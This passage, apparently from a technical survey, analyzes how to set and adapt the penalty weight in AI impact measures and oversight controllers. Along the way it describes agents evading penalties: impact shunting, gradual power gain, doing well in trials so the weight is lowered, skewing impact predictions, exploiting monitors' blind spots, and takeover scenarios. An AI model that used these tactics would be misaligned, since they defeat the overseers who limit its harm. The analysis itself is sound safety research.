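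Lowering the weight step by step is safe only if the starting weight is high enough and the steps are too small to skip the range where the agent is both useful and safe. The trials must also reveal danger before it does harm, and the designer must know when to stop.

### Choosing the starting weight

If task scores run from 0 to 1, a plan can beat doing nothing only if its impact is below 1/λ. A high enough weight therefore rules out every plan with appreciable impact, but how high depends on the units of the impact measure. TurnTrout illustrates this with an exercise in which a team has proved that its agent has a buffer of 1, so the top of the safe band is at least twice the bottom. The team plans to start at λ = 1 and lower the weight gradually. This could still be unsafe, because the buffer is only relative and the team has not shown that λ = 1 is above the bottom of the band.

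Suppose the designers of the paperclip agent measured impact in units a thousand times larger. The good plan would have an impact of 0.002 and the catastrophe 0.02. The safe band for λ would run from 400 down to about 16.7, still a factor of 24. An agent that started at λ = 1 would already be below that band and would take over the steelworks in its first trial.

TurnTrout solves this by basing the starting weight on the impact of a trivial act, such as making one paperclip. If λ is 1 divided by that impact, the agent can't gain from any plan that changes the world more than making a paperclip does. If making a paperclip has an impact of 0.001 in the original units, the starting weight is 1,000. In the larger units, the starting weight is 1 million. Each is 2,500 times the top of the band in the same units, so the choice of units no longer matters.

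The agent might try to loosen the penalty by making this unit larger. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner imagines a device that makes one paperclip when it receives a signal. The agent keeps re-estimating the device's impact and is penalized for any action it expects to increase that impact. The designer can also use the smallest non-zero impact among 50 similar acts, because the unit can be smaller than a paperclip's true impact but not larger. These safeguards don't help against a harmful plan with a measured impact of zero, because no weight can rule it out.

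### How large the steps can be

Lindner and colleagues warn that a search with a fixed step size might always jump from inaction to unsafe behaviour. For example, if the designer lowers the weight by 0.5 each time, the search goes from 0.5, where the paperclip agent does nothing, to 0, where it causes the catastrophe. This skips the weights between 0.4 and 0.0167, where the agent is both useful and safe. Any step smaller than the width of that band, 0.383, would land in it, but the designer can't tell how small the step must be without knowing roughly how wide the band is.

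Dividing λ by a fixed factor k avoids this problem if k is less than 1 + b. Let U be the top of the band and L the bottom, so that U is at least (1 + b)L. After the last weight at or above U, the next weight is below U but at least U/k, which is at least (1 + b)L/k. Since k is less than 1 + b, this is above L, so the search lands in the band. For example, dividing by 1.5 can't miss a band with a buffer of 1.

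The table compares searches that start at λ = 400,000, a million times the top of the paperclip band.

| Change at each step | Steps to reach the band | First weight in the band |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract 0.5 | Never lands in it | None |
| Divide by 1.5 | 35 | 0.27 |
| Divide by 1.1 | 145 | 0.398 |
| Add the starting value of 1/λ to 1/λ | About 1 million | Just below 0.4 |

Starting with a weight a billion times too high would add only about 51 steps to the search that divides by 1.5, so a designer who is unsure where to start can choose a very high weight.

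The last row is TurnTrout's own suggestion to start with R (1/λ) equal to one paperclip's impact and increase it by that amount each time. The first step halves λ, but the thousandth lowers it by only 0.1%. Such small steps are unlikely to miss a band, but the agent could stay idle for a million of them, as in Armstrong and Levinstein's warning about an abrupt jump.

Lindner and colleagues' warning also applies to division if nobody has established the buffer. Suppose the catastrophe has an impact of 3 instead of 20, so the band runs only from 0.4 to 0.3. Dividing by 1.5 takes the search from 0.41 straight to 0.27, where the catastrophe is optimal. Dividing by 1.1 would have reached 0.398, where the agent carries out the modest plan. The designer can use Turner's buffer criterion to choose a small enough factor, but only with a sound estimate of the ratio between catastrophic and reasonable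 impacts.

A designer who knows the absolute sizes of the impacts can pick a weight from the band that the criterion guarantees, without searching. The search is for designers who are confident about the ratio but don't know the absolute sizes.

### When to stop

*Towards a New Impact Measure* advises stopping as soon as the system is useful, because nobody knows which plans the next step will allow until they try it. In the original example, the search that divides λ by 1.5 at each step reaches the good plan at λ = 0.27. The next six steps don't change the agent's behaviour, but the seventh produces the catastrophe, so a designer would be wrong to take the six uneventful steps as evidence of safety.

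If the buffer is known, the weight can safely be lowered a little further. The top of the band can't be higher than the last weight at which the agent wasn't useful, so with a buffer of 1 and steps of 1.5, every weight down to three-quarters of the first useful one must be safe. In the example, this covers weights down to about 0.21.

The designer also has to decide in advance what counts as satisfactory, and some harmless plan has to meet that standard. If the designer will accept only a second workshop, and no weight makes building one optimal, the search will pass through the whole band and end in the catastrophe. A lower limit on λ would prevent this, but setting one requires an estimate of the mildest catastrophe's absolute impact. Turner agrees with a critic that the procedure invites abuse by greedy people, but he knows of no automatic way to find the lowest workable safe level of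 impact without building in human values.

Idleness can also mislead the designer, because an agent that starts from scratch, like the five-move learner, may stay idle until λ is far below the safe band. The designer therefore needs to check that training hasn't failed before lowering λ again.

An agent that looks inactive may also be waiting. In one of Turner's gridworlds, the agent has to cross a dog's path to reach its goal. An AUP agent waited until near the end of its plan before crossing, because the penalty is calculated as if the agent stops after each action, and stopping in the dog's path would have had a large impact. If the trial had ended early, the agent would have looked inactive.

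### Harm that the testers can't see

If the designer knows the buffer, uses small enough steps and stops at the first useful behaviour, no catastrophic plan runs. Testers then only have to check whether the agent is useful. Without a known buffer, they also have to check whether it is dangerous, and Naiff and Goel doubt that they can always tell. The agent may foresee long-term effects that the testers don't, so the testers may lower the weight below the safe range without noticing.

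Suppose the catastrophe is a takeover with an impact of 3, and the search has just lowered the weight from 0.41 to 0.27 in one step. The takeover plan starts the same way as the good plan, with ordering wire and running the machines all day, and nobody could recognize it for two years. Testers who watch for a month will see a productive agent and stop the search at a weight for which the takeover is optimal.

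Naiff and Goel relate this to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get an AI to reveal what it knows when people can't check for themselves. A partial remedy might be to read the agent's prediction of its plan's impact, which it needs to calculate its penalty. A prediction of 20 would stand out if the testers expected about 2, but a prediction of 3 might not. The check is therefore weakest when the band is narrow, which is also when the search is most likely to skip over it. Naiff and Goel add that the agent has an incentive to alter its model of the world so that it predicts less impact.

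An agent might also behave well in the trials so that the designer will lower the weight. Turner argues in *Towards a New Impact Measure* that starting with a strict penalty prevents this, because any help the agent gave a later, less restricted version of itself would count as impact. The agent would instead do its task as well as it could under the current penalty. He also expects an AUP agent to do small bad things only when it is practically sure people won't find out, because it tends to avoid actions that would lead them to switch it off. The remaining harm would therefore be the kind that trials miss.

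### Harm that arrives after the measurement ends

Both the impact measure and the testers can miss some delayed harm. An AUP agent that compares futures over a limited period isn't penalized for effects after that period. Turner describes a tactic he calls impact shunting, in which the agent sets up a mechanism that delays the impact until the period is over.

Lowering the weight slowly gives no protection against a plan whose impact the penalty fails to measure. Suppose the paperclip agent could delay most of the takeover, so that the measured impact was only 1. This plan would score 1, compared with 0.4 for the modest plan with the same measured impact, so it would become optimal as soon as λ fell below 1. The search would reach it before any harmless useful plan, because a plan with hidden impact looks like the most efficient one available.

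A longer period would catch more of these plans, but the distant future is difficult to predict. Lindner and colleagues also point out that the simulation usually assumes the agent does nothing after its current action. An agent that jumps can't plan its landing under this assumption, so a longer simulation may penalize it for harm it would prevent.

Turner suggests also penalizing any action that doesn't improve the agent's prospects of achieving its goal, compared with doing nothing. Setting up a delay doesn't make any paperclips, so the agent would be penalized for it. He considers the idea promising but unproven, and thinks it might be too strict.

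### Real trials and simulated trials

Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a series of low-impact AIs could together have a large impact, so real-world trials could do damage together even if each one is harmless. Dividing λ by a fixed factor between trials helps to limit the total impact. With scores between 0 and 1, the impact of each trial is at most 1/λ. If the factor is 1.5, the limits for all the earlier trials add up to less than twice the limit for the last one. With TurnTrout's equal additions to 1/λ, a thousand trials have a combined limit about 500 times that of the last. These sums assume that impacts are additive. The penalty may not measure the total, because an inaction baseline that restarts with each trial includes any damage from earlier trials.

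Simulated trials avoid real damage. Lindner and colleagues describe testing an agent in a series of environments that increasingly resemble the one where it will work. For example, a designer could run a trading AI on historical data and then give it extreme inputs.

However, a weight that is safe in the simulation may not be safe in the real world. Suppose the simulated takeover of the steelworks has an impact of 20, and the designer settles on λ = 0.05. If the real takeover has an impact of only 5, taking over is optimal at any weight below 0.1, so the deployed agent will do it. If the designer had stopped the simulated search at 0.27, the agent would still be safe. If the simulation instead understates the impact of useful work, the deployed agent may do nothing, and the designer must decide whether to continue the search in the real world.

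### Stopping rules from statistics

Fixed sequence testing is a formal statistical version of this search. The user tests settings in a predetermined order, from the most likely to be safe to the least, and stops at the first one that fails. *Learn then Test* (2021) applies this method to machine-learning systems. *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (2022) starts with sets of recommendations small enough to be certain of meeting an error limit, then enlarges them until a test fails. *When to Forget* (2026) uses fixed sequence testing to decide what a long-running AI agent can remove from its working context. If no removal policy passes, the agent keeps everything, much as an impact-penalized agent falls back on doing nothing.

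The chance of approving an unsafe setting doesn't grow with the number of settings. *Risk-Controlled KV-Cache Eviction* (2026), a paper on how much stored context a language model can discard to save memory, explains that the procedure can't approve any unsafe setting without first approving the earliest unsafe one in the sequence. If each test wrongly approves an unsafe setting at most 5% of the time, the whole search also approves one at most 5% of the time. Without the stopping rule, 35 independent tests of unsafe settings could approve at least one of them 83% of the time.

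These methods find the least cautious setting that passes by continuing until a test fails. A failed test on stored data does no harm, but in a failed trial the paperclip agent could take over. The methods also need many trials. To show with 95% confidence that an agent causes harm in fewer than 1% of runs, a designer needs 299 independent runs without any harm. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million harmless runs.

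The guarantees also depend on the trials resembling later use. The guarantee in *Risk-Controlled KV-Cache Eviction* doesn't cover a change in the mix of tasks after deployment. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) describes testing in rounds with fresh data, which would suit a designer who runs the agent at one weight after another, but every round has to draw from the same distribution. *When to Forget* requires future tasks to use the same measurement protocol as the trials, and its guarantee covers only the harms that protocol defines. It therefore doesn't cover harm that the testers can't observe, as Naiff and Goel's objection would suggest.

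Step size is the only thing theory fully settles, and only if the designer already knows the buffer. Theory can also provide a safe starting weight if the impact measure doesn't miss any serious harm. In theory, the designer should stop at the first useful behaviour, but people have to decide what is useful enough and then resist lowering the weight further. No theory yet provides a trial that reliably exposes a catastrophic plan before it does damage, so the safety of the search depends mainly on how good the designer's reasons are for believing the band is wide.

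## Can the weight be set from feedback while the agent runs?

A designer who lowers λ by hand has to judge every trial and decide when to stop. A controller can instead raise λ automatically after the agent causes harm and lower it after harmless steps. The designer then chooses how much harm to tolerate instead of choosing λ. A harm tolerance is easier to interpret than λ because it doesn't depend on the units of the impact measure.

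### Lagrangian methods

In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent receives a reward and, separately, a cost, such as 1 for each step in which it touches a hazard. It has to earn as much reward as it can while keeping its expected cost per episode within a limit d. Lagrangian methods train the agent on reward minus λ times cost and adjust λ during training. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, give the standard update as

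$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda_k + K\,(J_k - d)\bigr),$$

where $J_k$ is the agent's current average cost and K is a step size. With a limit of 25 and a step size of 0.01, an average cost of 45 raises λ by 0.2, and an average cost of 15 lowers it by 0.1. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price of violating the limit, and warns that this kind of learning can oscillate.

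The oscillation arises because λ adds up past violations. It rises as long as the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost falls back to the limit. The penalty is then too heavy, and the agent becomes overcautious. λ falls while the cost is below the limit and reaches its lowest point just as the cost rises through the limit again. An agent can therefore exceed the limit many times during training, even if it eventually learns to stay within it.

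Stooke and colleagues recognized this as a familiar fault of controllers that respond only to accumulated error, and added two terms engineers commonly use to correct it. One is proportional to the current violation, so it shrinks as soon as the cost starts to fall. The other responds to how fast the cost is rising, so it can raise λ before the agent reaches the limit.

They tested the new controller in Safety Gym, where simulated robots move towards goals through an arena of hazards. Under the standard update, the cost oscillated or overshot the limit in most environments. In a difficult task with a four-legged robot, the proportional term removed the oscillations and the robot still earned a good reward. A much larger step size K also removed them, but λ then swung between extremes and the robot earned less.

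This improvement may not hold in every setting. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between the improved controller and a standard Lagrangian method, even after considerable tuning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports less oscillation with a controller that also estimates and compensates for disturbances, but tested it only in simulation.

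Feedback doesn't entirely remove the problem of units, because the controller's step sizes, like λ itself, have to grow in proportion to the rewards. Stooke and colleagues avoided this by rescaling the cost's influence on learning to match the reward's. The robot then learned almost the same way when they multiplied or divided its rewards by ten.

The problem is more serious if the agent is a perfect optimizer that switches abruptly between plans. Suppose the designer of the paperclip agent uses impact as the cost and sets a limit of 10. When λ is just above 1/60, the agent chooses the good plan, which has an impact of 2, so the controller lowers λ. When λ is below 1/60, the agent chooses the catastrophe, which has an impact of 20, so the controller raises λ. With small steps, λ stays close to 1/60 and the agent chooses the catastrophe in 4/9 of the rounds, which makes the average impact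 10. This average meets the limit, but the mixture of plans is the same one that nobody would accept as deliberate randomization.

*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar jump in λ itself. If the agent's behaviour stays fixed, the optimal multiplier is zero when the cost is below the limit and the largest allowed value when it is above. The paper adds a quadratic term so that λ changes smoothly instead, but this wouldn't give the paperclip agent a plan between the good one and the catastrophic one.

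### Conformal decision theory

Lagrangian methods usually adjust λ while the agent is training. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, adjust it while a system is in use, and prove a limit on the average harm after any number of rounds. After each decision, the controller observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and updates

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha),$$

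where α is the target rate of harm and η is the step size.

Suppose the loss is 1 for a harmful round and 0 for a harmless one, the target is 5% and the step size is 0.3. A harmful round raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless round lowers it by 0.015, so 19 harmless rounds cancel one harmful round. Over time, λ therefore rises if more than one round in 20 is harmful and falls if fewer are.

The proof requires the system to be "eventually safe", meaning that there is some value such that, if the controller keeps λ at or above it for a fixed number of rounds, the average loss over those rounds is no higher than the target. Allowing several rounds accommodates systems that can't respond at once, such as a robot that needs several steps to change course. The proof doesn't assume that future situations resemble past ones, and it holds even if an adversary chooses them.

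λ must also be free to rise as far as that safe value. Some controllers have a cap, and *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how designers might choose one. They tested eight fixed weights from 0.3 to 1,000 and set the cap at the largest weight up to which the agent kept more than 75% of its unpenalized return. This protects performance, but a cap chosen this way could be too low to prevent harm.

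Lekeufack and colleagues tested their controller on a simulated robot crossing a busy area, using recorded movements of real pedestrians. The weight λ set the robot's reward for keeping away from people, and the target was an average distance of at least 2 metres from the nearest person.

| Planner | Time to goal | Closest approach | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive, λ = 0 | 8.6 s | 0.16 m | Yes |
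| Controller, η = 50 | 20.0 s | 0.61 m | Yes |
| Controller, η = 100 | 17.4 s | 1.14 m | No |
| Controller, η = 1,000 | 16.2 s | 1.27 m | No |
| Conservative, fixed λ | Never arrived | 2.27 m | No |

The controller reached the goal where the conservative planner got stuck, but with the smallest step size in the table it adapted too slowly to avoid a collision. The designer therefore still has to choose a step size, and a poor choice can be dangerous. Even in the safe runs, the robot came well within 2 metres of someone, because the target applied only to the average. These results come from one scene, so they don't show how often such a robot would collide. The theory also doesn't guarantee how much useful work the system will do.

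### Calibrated Collective Oversight

Overman and Bayati's Calibrated Collective Oversight combines this controller with a penalty modelled on AUP. It replaces AUP's auxiliary goals with scores from overseers, which can be smaller language models, hand-written safety checks or anything else that outputs a number.

In each round, the main agent gives every candidate action a a utility U(a). One candidate is a cautious baseline action, a₀, such as deferring to a person. Each overseer i gives every candidate a score $q_i$, and the penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and the baseline's:

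$$\Delta(a) = \sum_i \left| q_i(a) - q_i(a_0) \right|.$$

The system takes the action with the highest U(a) − λΔ(a), or the baseline if there is a tie. It then observes the loss and updates λ by the conformal rule.

For example, suppose a harmful action has a utility of 0.8 and the baseline has 0.3. Three overseers each give the baseline 0.9, and they give the harmful action 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5. The differences are 0.1, 0 and 0.4, so the penalty is their sum, 0.5. By the switching rule, the system chooses the harmful action over the baseline only if λ is below 0.5/0.5 = 1. The overseers don't have to agree about what is wrong, and in this example the second one noticed no problem.

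If the third overseer had also missed the problem and scored the action 0.9, the penalty would be only 0.1 and λ would have to reach 5 to stop the action. If no overseer's score changed, the penalty would be zero and no λ would stop it. The method's main theorem excludes this case by assuming that every action except the baseline has a positive penalty. Because the method uses absolute values, it also penalizes actions the overseers consider safer than the baseline, just as AUP penalizes gains in ability.

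### How the guarantee works

Let $\bar\lambda$ be the threshold at or above which the system always takes the baseline action. Overman and Bayati assume that the baseline causes no loss, so no harm occurs while $\lambda \ge \bar\lambda$.

The rest of the proof is mostly bookkeeping. Adding up the updates over n rounds and rearranging gives

$$\text{average loss} = \alpha + \frac{\lambda_{\text{last}} - \lambda_{\text{first}}}{\eta\, n}.$$

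The average can exceed the target by much only if λ has risen a long way. But λ can rise only after a loss, losses occur only below the threshold, and one update raises λ by at most η. If λ starts no higher than $\bar\lambda + \eta$, it can never go above that value. Substituting this for the last λ gives Theorem 4.10:

$$\text{average loss} \;\le\; \alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_{\text{first}})/\eta + 1}{n}.$$

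Suppose the target is 5%, the threshold is 1, λ starts at 0, the step size is 0.3 and the system runs for 300 rounds. The extra term is (1/0.3 + 1)/300, or about 1.4%, so the average loss is at most 6.4%. If each loss is either 0 or 1, at most 19 rounds can be harmful, compared with 15 if the average loss stayed within the target.

The extra term shrinks as the system runs longer. With the same settings, the bound is 19.4% after 30 rounds and 5.1% after 3,000. Poor overseers make the term larger. With a threshold of 5 instead of 1, the bound after 300 rounds rises to 10.9%. A smaller step size also raises the bound, to 16.4% at η = 0.03.

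The early harm that the bound allows can happen. If a harmful action is attractive at every λ below 1, a system that starts at 0 causes harm in each of its first four rounds, as λ rises through 0.285, 0.57 and 0.855 to 1.14. Overman and Bayati use a similar example to prove that no analysis of this controller could make the extra term much smaller in general. A higher starting λ avoids this harm, but choosing one that is high enough requires some idea of the threshold.

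The formula for the average loss also shows that if λ ends near where it started, the average loss is close to α, even if the agent could have done its work with less harm. After a long run without harm, λ can become negative, and the system then favours actions that worry the overseers. A designer can prevent this by never letting λ fall below zero, as Overman and Bayati did in one experiment, and the upper bound on harm still holds.

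### Results in text games and a gridworld

Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventures in which players can often advance by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the games, and five overseers based on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored its options for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The baseline was the available action with the fewest ethical violations, and the loss counted only violations beyond that minimum. They started λ at 0, used a step size of 0.1, and ran each game ten times for 100 steps.

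| Agent | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cautious | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| Unconstrained, λ = 0 | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

The violation rate stayed within about three percentage points of every target. It slightly exceeded the 5% target in both games, which Overman and Bayati attribute to the small number of steps. As intended, the controller raised λ further when the target was stricter. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, the highest λ averaged 0.82 at the 5% target and 0.49 at the 15% target.

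The amount of reward lost to caution differed between the games. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, the agent with a 15% target got about as much reward as the unconstrained agent, with about 40% fewer violations. In *Pendragon Rising*, the same target cut violations by 60% but also cut the reward by about a fifth. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this experiment, because a single action can result in several excess violations, which makes its loss greater than 1.

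In a code-repair test of 300 tasks, the controller kept the rate of harmful patches at 5.0% for a 5% target and 9.7% for a 10% target. It solved 14.3% of the tasks at the 5% target and 15.3% at the 10% target. An unconstrained agent solved 29.0%, but its rate of harmful patches was 55.0%. An always-cautious agent produced no harmful patches and solved 12.0%.

These experiments compare the controller against no penalty and against complete caution, but not against a well-chosen fixed weight. Overman and Bayati made that comparison in a gridworld where an agent crosses a field of animals to reach a goal. The animals are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter, and the agent harms any in the cell it enters. Staying put is the baseline, and both methods use the same AUP penalty, with one auxiliary goal for each of eight species.

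A fixed λ of 0.2 caused harm in 22.5% of steps, and a controller with a target of 22.5% caused harm in 22.9%. The controller earned more reward, 70 compared with 62, and its rate of harmful steps varied less between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points compared with 1.3. The lower variation is largely a result of the controller's design, because its average rate of harmful steps can't move far from the target over 1,000 steps unless λ changes a great deal.

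Overman and Bayati also ran both agents for 70 steps from the same starting conditions in each season:

| Season | Agent | Animals harmed | Longest wait (steps) | Cells visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | Fixed λ | 88 | 24 | 34 |
| Summer | Controller | 61 | 14 | 24 |
| Winter | Fixed λ | 19 | 33 | 19 |
| Winter | Controller | 55 | 12 | 36 |

With the fixed weight, the agent waited too long in winter, when there were fewer animals to harm. The controller relaxed the penalty, so the agent explored more, but it harmed almost three times as many animals that season as it did with the fixed weight. Overman and Bayati call this the correct trade-off because each cell held fewer animals, but the harm figures are numbers of animals, so they already reflect that. Over both seasons, the agent harmed 116 animals with the controller and 107 with the fixed weight. A constant target allows the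 agent the same number of harmful steps whether harm is easy or hard to avoid. The loss was also 1 for any harmful step, so entering a cell with ten animals raised λ no more than entering a cell with one.

### Harm the controller can't observe

The controller responds only to reported losses. If a monitor misses half of all harmful rounds at random, a reported rate of 5% corresponds to a true rate of 10%. If the monitor never detects some kind of harm, the controller counts those rounds as harmless and lowers λ after each one.

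Overman and Bayati prove that random errors matter less over time if they average zero. A systematic error can permanently raise the true rate by up to the size of the error. If reports arrive up to D rounds late, the bound grows by D/n, so a delay of 50 rounds would raise the earlier bound from 6.4% to 23.1%. If nobody could recognize a takeover for two years, it would not affect λ until it was too late.

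In the MACHIAVELLI experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 both played the games and identified the violations. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that true labels may be rare outside such tests, or may come from a separate judge that also makes mistakes.

The baseline has to be harmless too. If doing nothing caused harm in 8% of rounds and the target were 5%, λ would tend to rise without limit. The agent would end up always doing nothing and still miss its target. In the pedestrian simulation, a different planner sometimes froze, and pedestrians then sometimes walked into it. The always-cautious agent in MACHIAVELLI avoided this problem because the experimenters used the violation labels to choose its baseline. Outside a benchmark, a designer would need another way to identify the least harmful action before the agent acts.

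### Why an average can't rule out a disaster

A guarantee that at most 6.4% of 300 rounds will be harmful does not limit how bad those rounds are. One catastrophe in 300 rounds is a rate of 0.33%, well within the target. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method controls a long-run rate and is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes, and they recommend also monitoring individual actions.

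With the paperclip agent, the controller could cause the disaster. Suppose λ starts at 0.4, the top of the safe band, with the same target and step size as before. Each harmless round lowers λ by 0.015, so after 26 of them λ is 0.01. This is below 1/60, so the agent takes over the steelworks. The controller then raises λ by 0.285, but this doesn't undo the takeover. A designer who lowers λ by hand can stop at the first useful plan, whereas this controller keeps lowering it until something harmful happens.

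Setting the target to zero stops λ from falling but doesn't guarantee safety either. With a threshold of 1, a step size of 0.3 and a start at 0, the theorem still allows four harmful rounds before λ is high enough. Preventing the first one requires starting λ at or above the weight that prevents every catastrophe, a number the designer hoped not to need. A lower limit on λ has the same drawback.

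Averages can also hide severe harm in experiments with no true catastrophe. *Saute RL* measured the safety costs of a simulated car during training. The controller from Stooke and colleagues had an average cost of 13.7, compared with 19.9 for an agent with no safety constraint. But in the worst 1% of cases, the controller's costs were at least 83, up from 68 for the unconstrained agent.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) explains why guarantees about averages fail when harm is irreparable. In most learning theory, the goal is for the average error per round to fall to zero, which still permits any number of mistakes of any size. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 1/2 in the first round, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third, and so on. After 999 rounds, the average risk per round is about 0.65%, but the chance of having avoided catastrophe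 is only 1 in 1,000.

Plaut and colleagues multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round, and require the total extra risk to approach zero as the number of rounds grows. Their agent can't achieve this by trial and error, since an untried action might be disastrous, but it can ask a mentor what to do. They prove that, in general, an agent must either ask constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor could always avoid one.

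If, however, the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn and an action that is safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones, the agent can ask for help less and less often while its total extra risk falls to zero. A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), describes the basic idea as acting independently in familiar situations and asking for help in unfamiliar ones. Unlike the conformal controller, which becomes cautious only after harm has occurred, this agent becomes cautious when it lacks relevant experience. It is guaranteed only to avoid catastrophe almost as well as the mentor, so it needs a mentor who knows which actions are safe.

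## Can one setting serve tasks of very different ambition?

A designer who has found a good λ for one task would like to reuse it on the next. The same λ may fail because the designer measured reward or impact in different units, or because the new task needs more impact. Normalization mostly fixes the units problem, but the designer still has to decide how much impact to allow for each task.

### Units of reward and units of impact

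Turner and colleagues prove how λ must change when a designer rescales the task reward. Suppose the new reward is cR + b, where c is positive, and the designer also multiplies λ by c. The agent then receives

$$cR + b - c\lambda \times \text{penalty} \;=\; c\,(R - \lambda \times \text{penalty}) + b.$$

This is the old total multiplied by c, plus a constant, so the same behaviour is still optimal. If an agent earned 50 for finishing instead of 1, it would need a λ of 33.5 to behave as it did with a λ of 0.67. The designer can avoid this adjustment by scoring every task on the same scale, such as 0 to 1.

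Dividing the AUP penalty by the agent's total ability to achieve its auxiliary goals keeps the penalty the same when the units of those goals change, but not when a constant is added to the auxiliary rewards. In the gridworlds, these rewards lay between 0 and 1, and discounting limited the total from any one goal to 250. Adding 1 to the reward at every step of a run that never ended would add 250 to each total. The differences in the numerator would stay the same, but the denominator would at least double, so the penalty would fall by at least half. Turner and colleagues also allow the designer to divide by the penalty for some mild action instead, and they prove that the constant then has no effect.

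A worse drawback of dividing by total ability is that an agent can avoid most of the penalty by gaining power gradually, because the denominator grows with its power. Suppose an agent increases its ability to achieve every auxiliary goal by 1% per step. Each step incurs a penalty of 0.01λ, so after about 700 steps the agent is a thousand times as capable and has incurred a total penalty of about 7λ. The same gain in a single step would incur a penalty of 999λ.

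*Towards a New Impact Measure* uses the impact of making one paperclip as its unit. The agent maximizes its task score minus λ times its total impact, where λ is 1 divided by N units. If scores run from 0 to 1, no plan with more than N paperclips' worth of impact is worth carrying out. A designer can at least picture an impact of N paperclips, which is hard to do with λ.

With a fixed unit, the agent gains nothing by splitting an action into smaller ones. If its ability to achieve some goal rises by 3 and then by 4, the penalties add up to the penalty for a single rise of 7. If the ability rises by 3 and then falls by 3, the agent incurs both penalties, although its ability ends where it started. The agent also keeps the smallest non-zero value it has calculated for the unit, so the unit can't grow as the agent gains power. Turner expects an agent with a solar system's worth of computing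 hardware to have about the same allowance as before, though it might make many times more paperclips by using it more efficiently.

Turner later proposed another normalization, intended for highly capable agents. This version drops the auxiliary goals and penalizes the agent only for becoming more able to do its own task. Let V(s) be the most reward the agent could collect from state s onwards, and let $s_a$ and $s_\varnothing$ be the states that follow from taking action a and from doing nothing. The penalty is

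$$\lambda\,\frac{\max\bigl(V(s_a) - V(s_\varnothing),\, 0\bigr)}{V(s) - Q(s,\varnothing)},$$

where the denominator is how much the agent would lose by doing nothing for one step.

A very capable agent loses almost nothing by waiting a moment, so the differences between its options can be tiny. Suppose it could earn 0.501 by acting at once and 0.500 after a pause, and some action would raise its later prospects by 0.0005. Dividing that increase by the value of doing nothing, 0.5, gives a penalty of 0.001λ, while dividing it by the loss from doing nothing, 0.001, gives 0.5λ. Turner reports that in Correction, the gridworld with the off-switch, the original learner disabled the switch at any λ up to 1, while the new version did so only when λ was 0.125 or below. The new version also doesn't penalize completing the level.

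The designer still has to change λ whenever the scale of the task reward changes. The penalty for one step is also generally no more than λ, however much power the agent gains from that step. Armstrong objected that an agent able to restrict its own future actions could undermine the penalty, for instance by building a second agent to restrict the first, and Turner largely agreed.

### An errand and a research programme

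Suppose a designer puts an agent's two tasks in the same units by scoring both from 0 to 1 and using one impact measure. On an errand, the useful plan scores 0.7 with an impact of 2, and the catastrophic plan scores 1 with an impact of 20. In a research programme, the useful and catastrophic plans have the same scores as on the errand, but their impacts are 60 and 600.

The switching rule gives a safe band of 0.0167 to 0.35 for the errand and 0.00056 to 0.0117 for the programme, so no single setting falls within both.

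| λ | Errand | Research programme |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 0.1 | Useful plan | Nothing |
| 0.014 | Catastrophe | Nothing |
| 0.005 | Catastrophe | Useful plan |
| 0.0003 | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |

A weight of 0.005 is sensible for the research programme, but on the errand it gives the useful plan a net score of 0.69 and the catastrophe a higher score of 0.9. At 0.014, the agent ignores the research and still causes a catastrophe on the errand.

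Measuring the allowance in Turner's paperclip unit doesn't make the ranges for the errand and the programme overlap. If making one paperclip has an impact of 0.001, the errand needs an allowance of between about 2,900 and 60,000 paperclips, and the programme needs between 86,000 and 1.8 million. *Towards a New Impact Measure* leaves open whether there could be a simple, fully general level of impact that is "good enough", but no such level exists for a set of tasks that includes these two.

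The top of each band is 21 times the bottom, but even such a large buffer on each task doesn't guarantee that a single weight will serve both. Tasks with the same scores and the same ratio between impacts can share a weight only if their useful plans' impacts differ by a factor smaller than the band's width, which is the ratio of its top to its bottom. The errand could therefore share a weight with a similar task whose useful impact is just under 42. If the buffer were only 2, the width would be 3 and the limit would be 6.

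The example also assumes that the errand's catastrophe, which has an impact of 20, doesn't help with the research. The agent could still carry it out while working on the programme. If the catastrophe scores less than about 0.23 as research, it is never optimal. But suppose it scores 0.4 because the seized resources would speed up the work. As λ falls, the agent does nothing until λ reaches 0.02, then carries out the catastrophe until λ reaches 0.0075, and only then does the useful research. A safe band still exists below 0.0075, but a designer who lowered λ step by step would reach the catastrophe first. If the catastrophe scored 0.7 or more, the useful plan would never be the sole optimum. An ambitious task is therefore risky when it would be advanced by catastrophes whose impact is small compared with that of the useful plan.

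### Setting an allowance for each task

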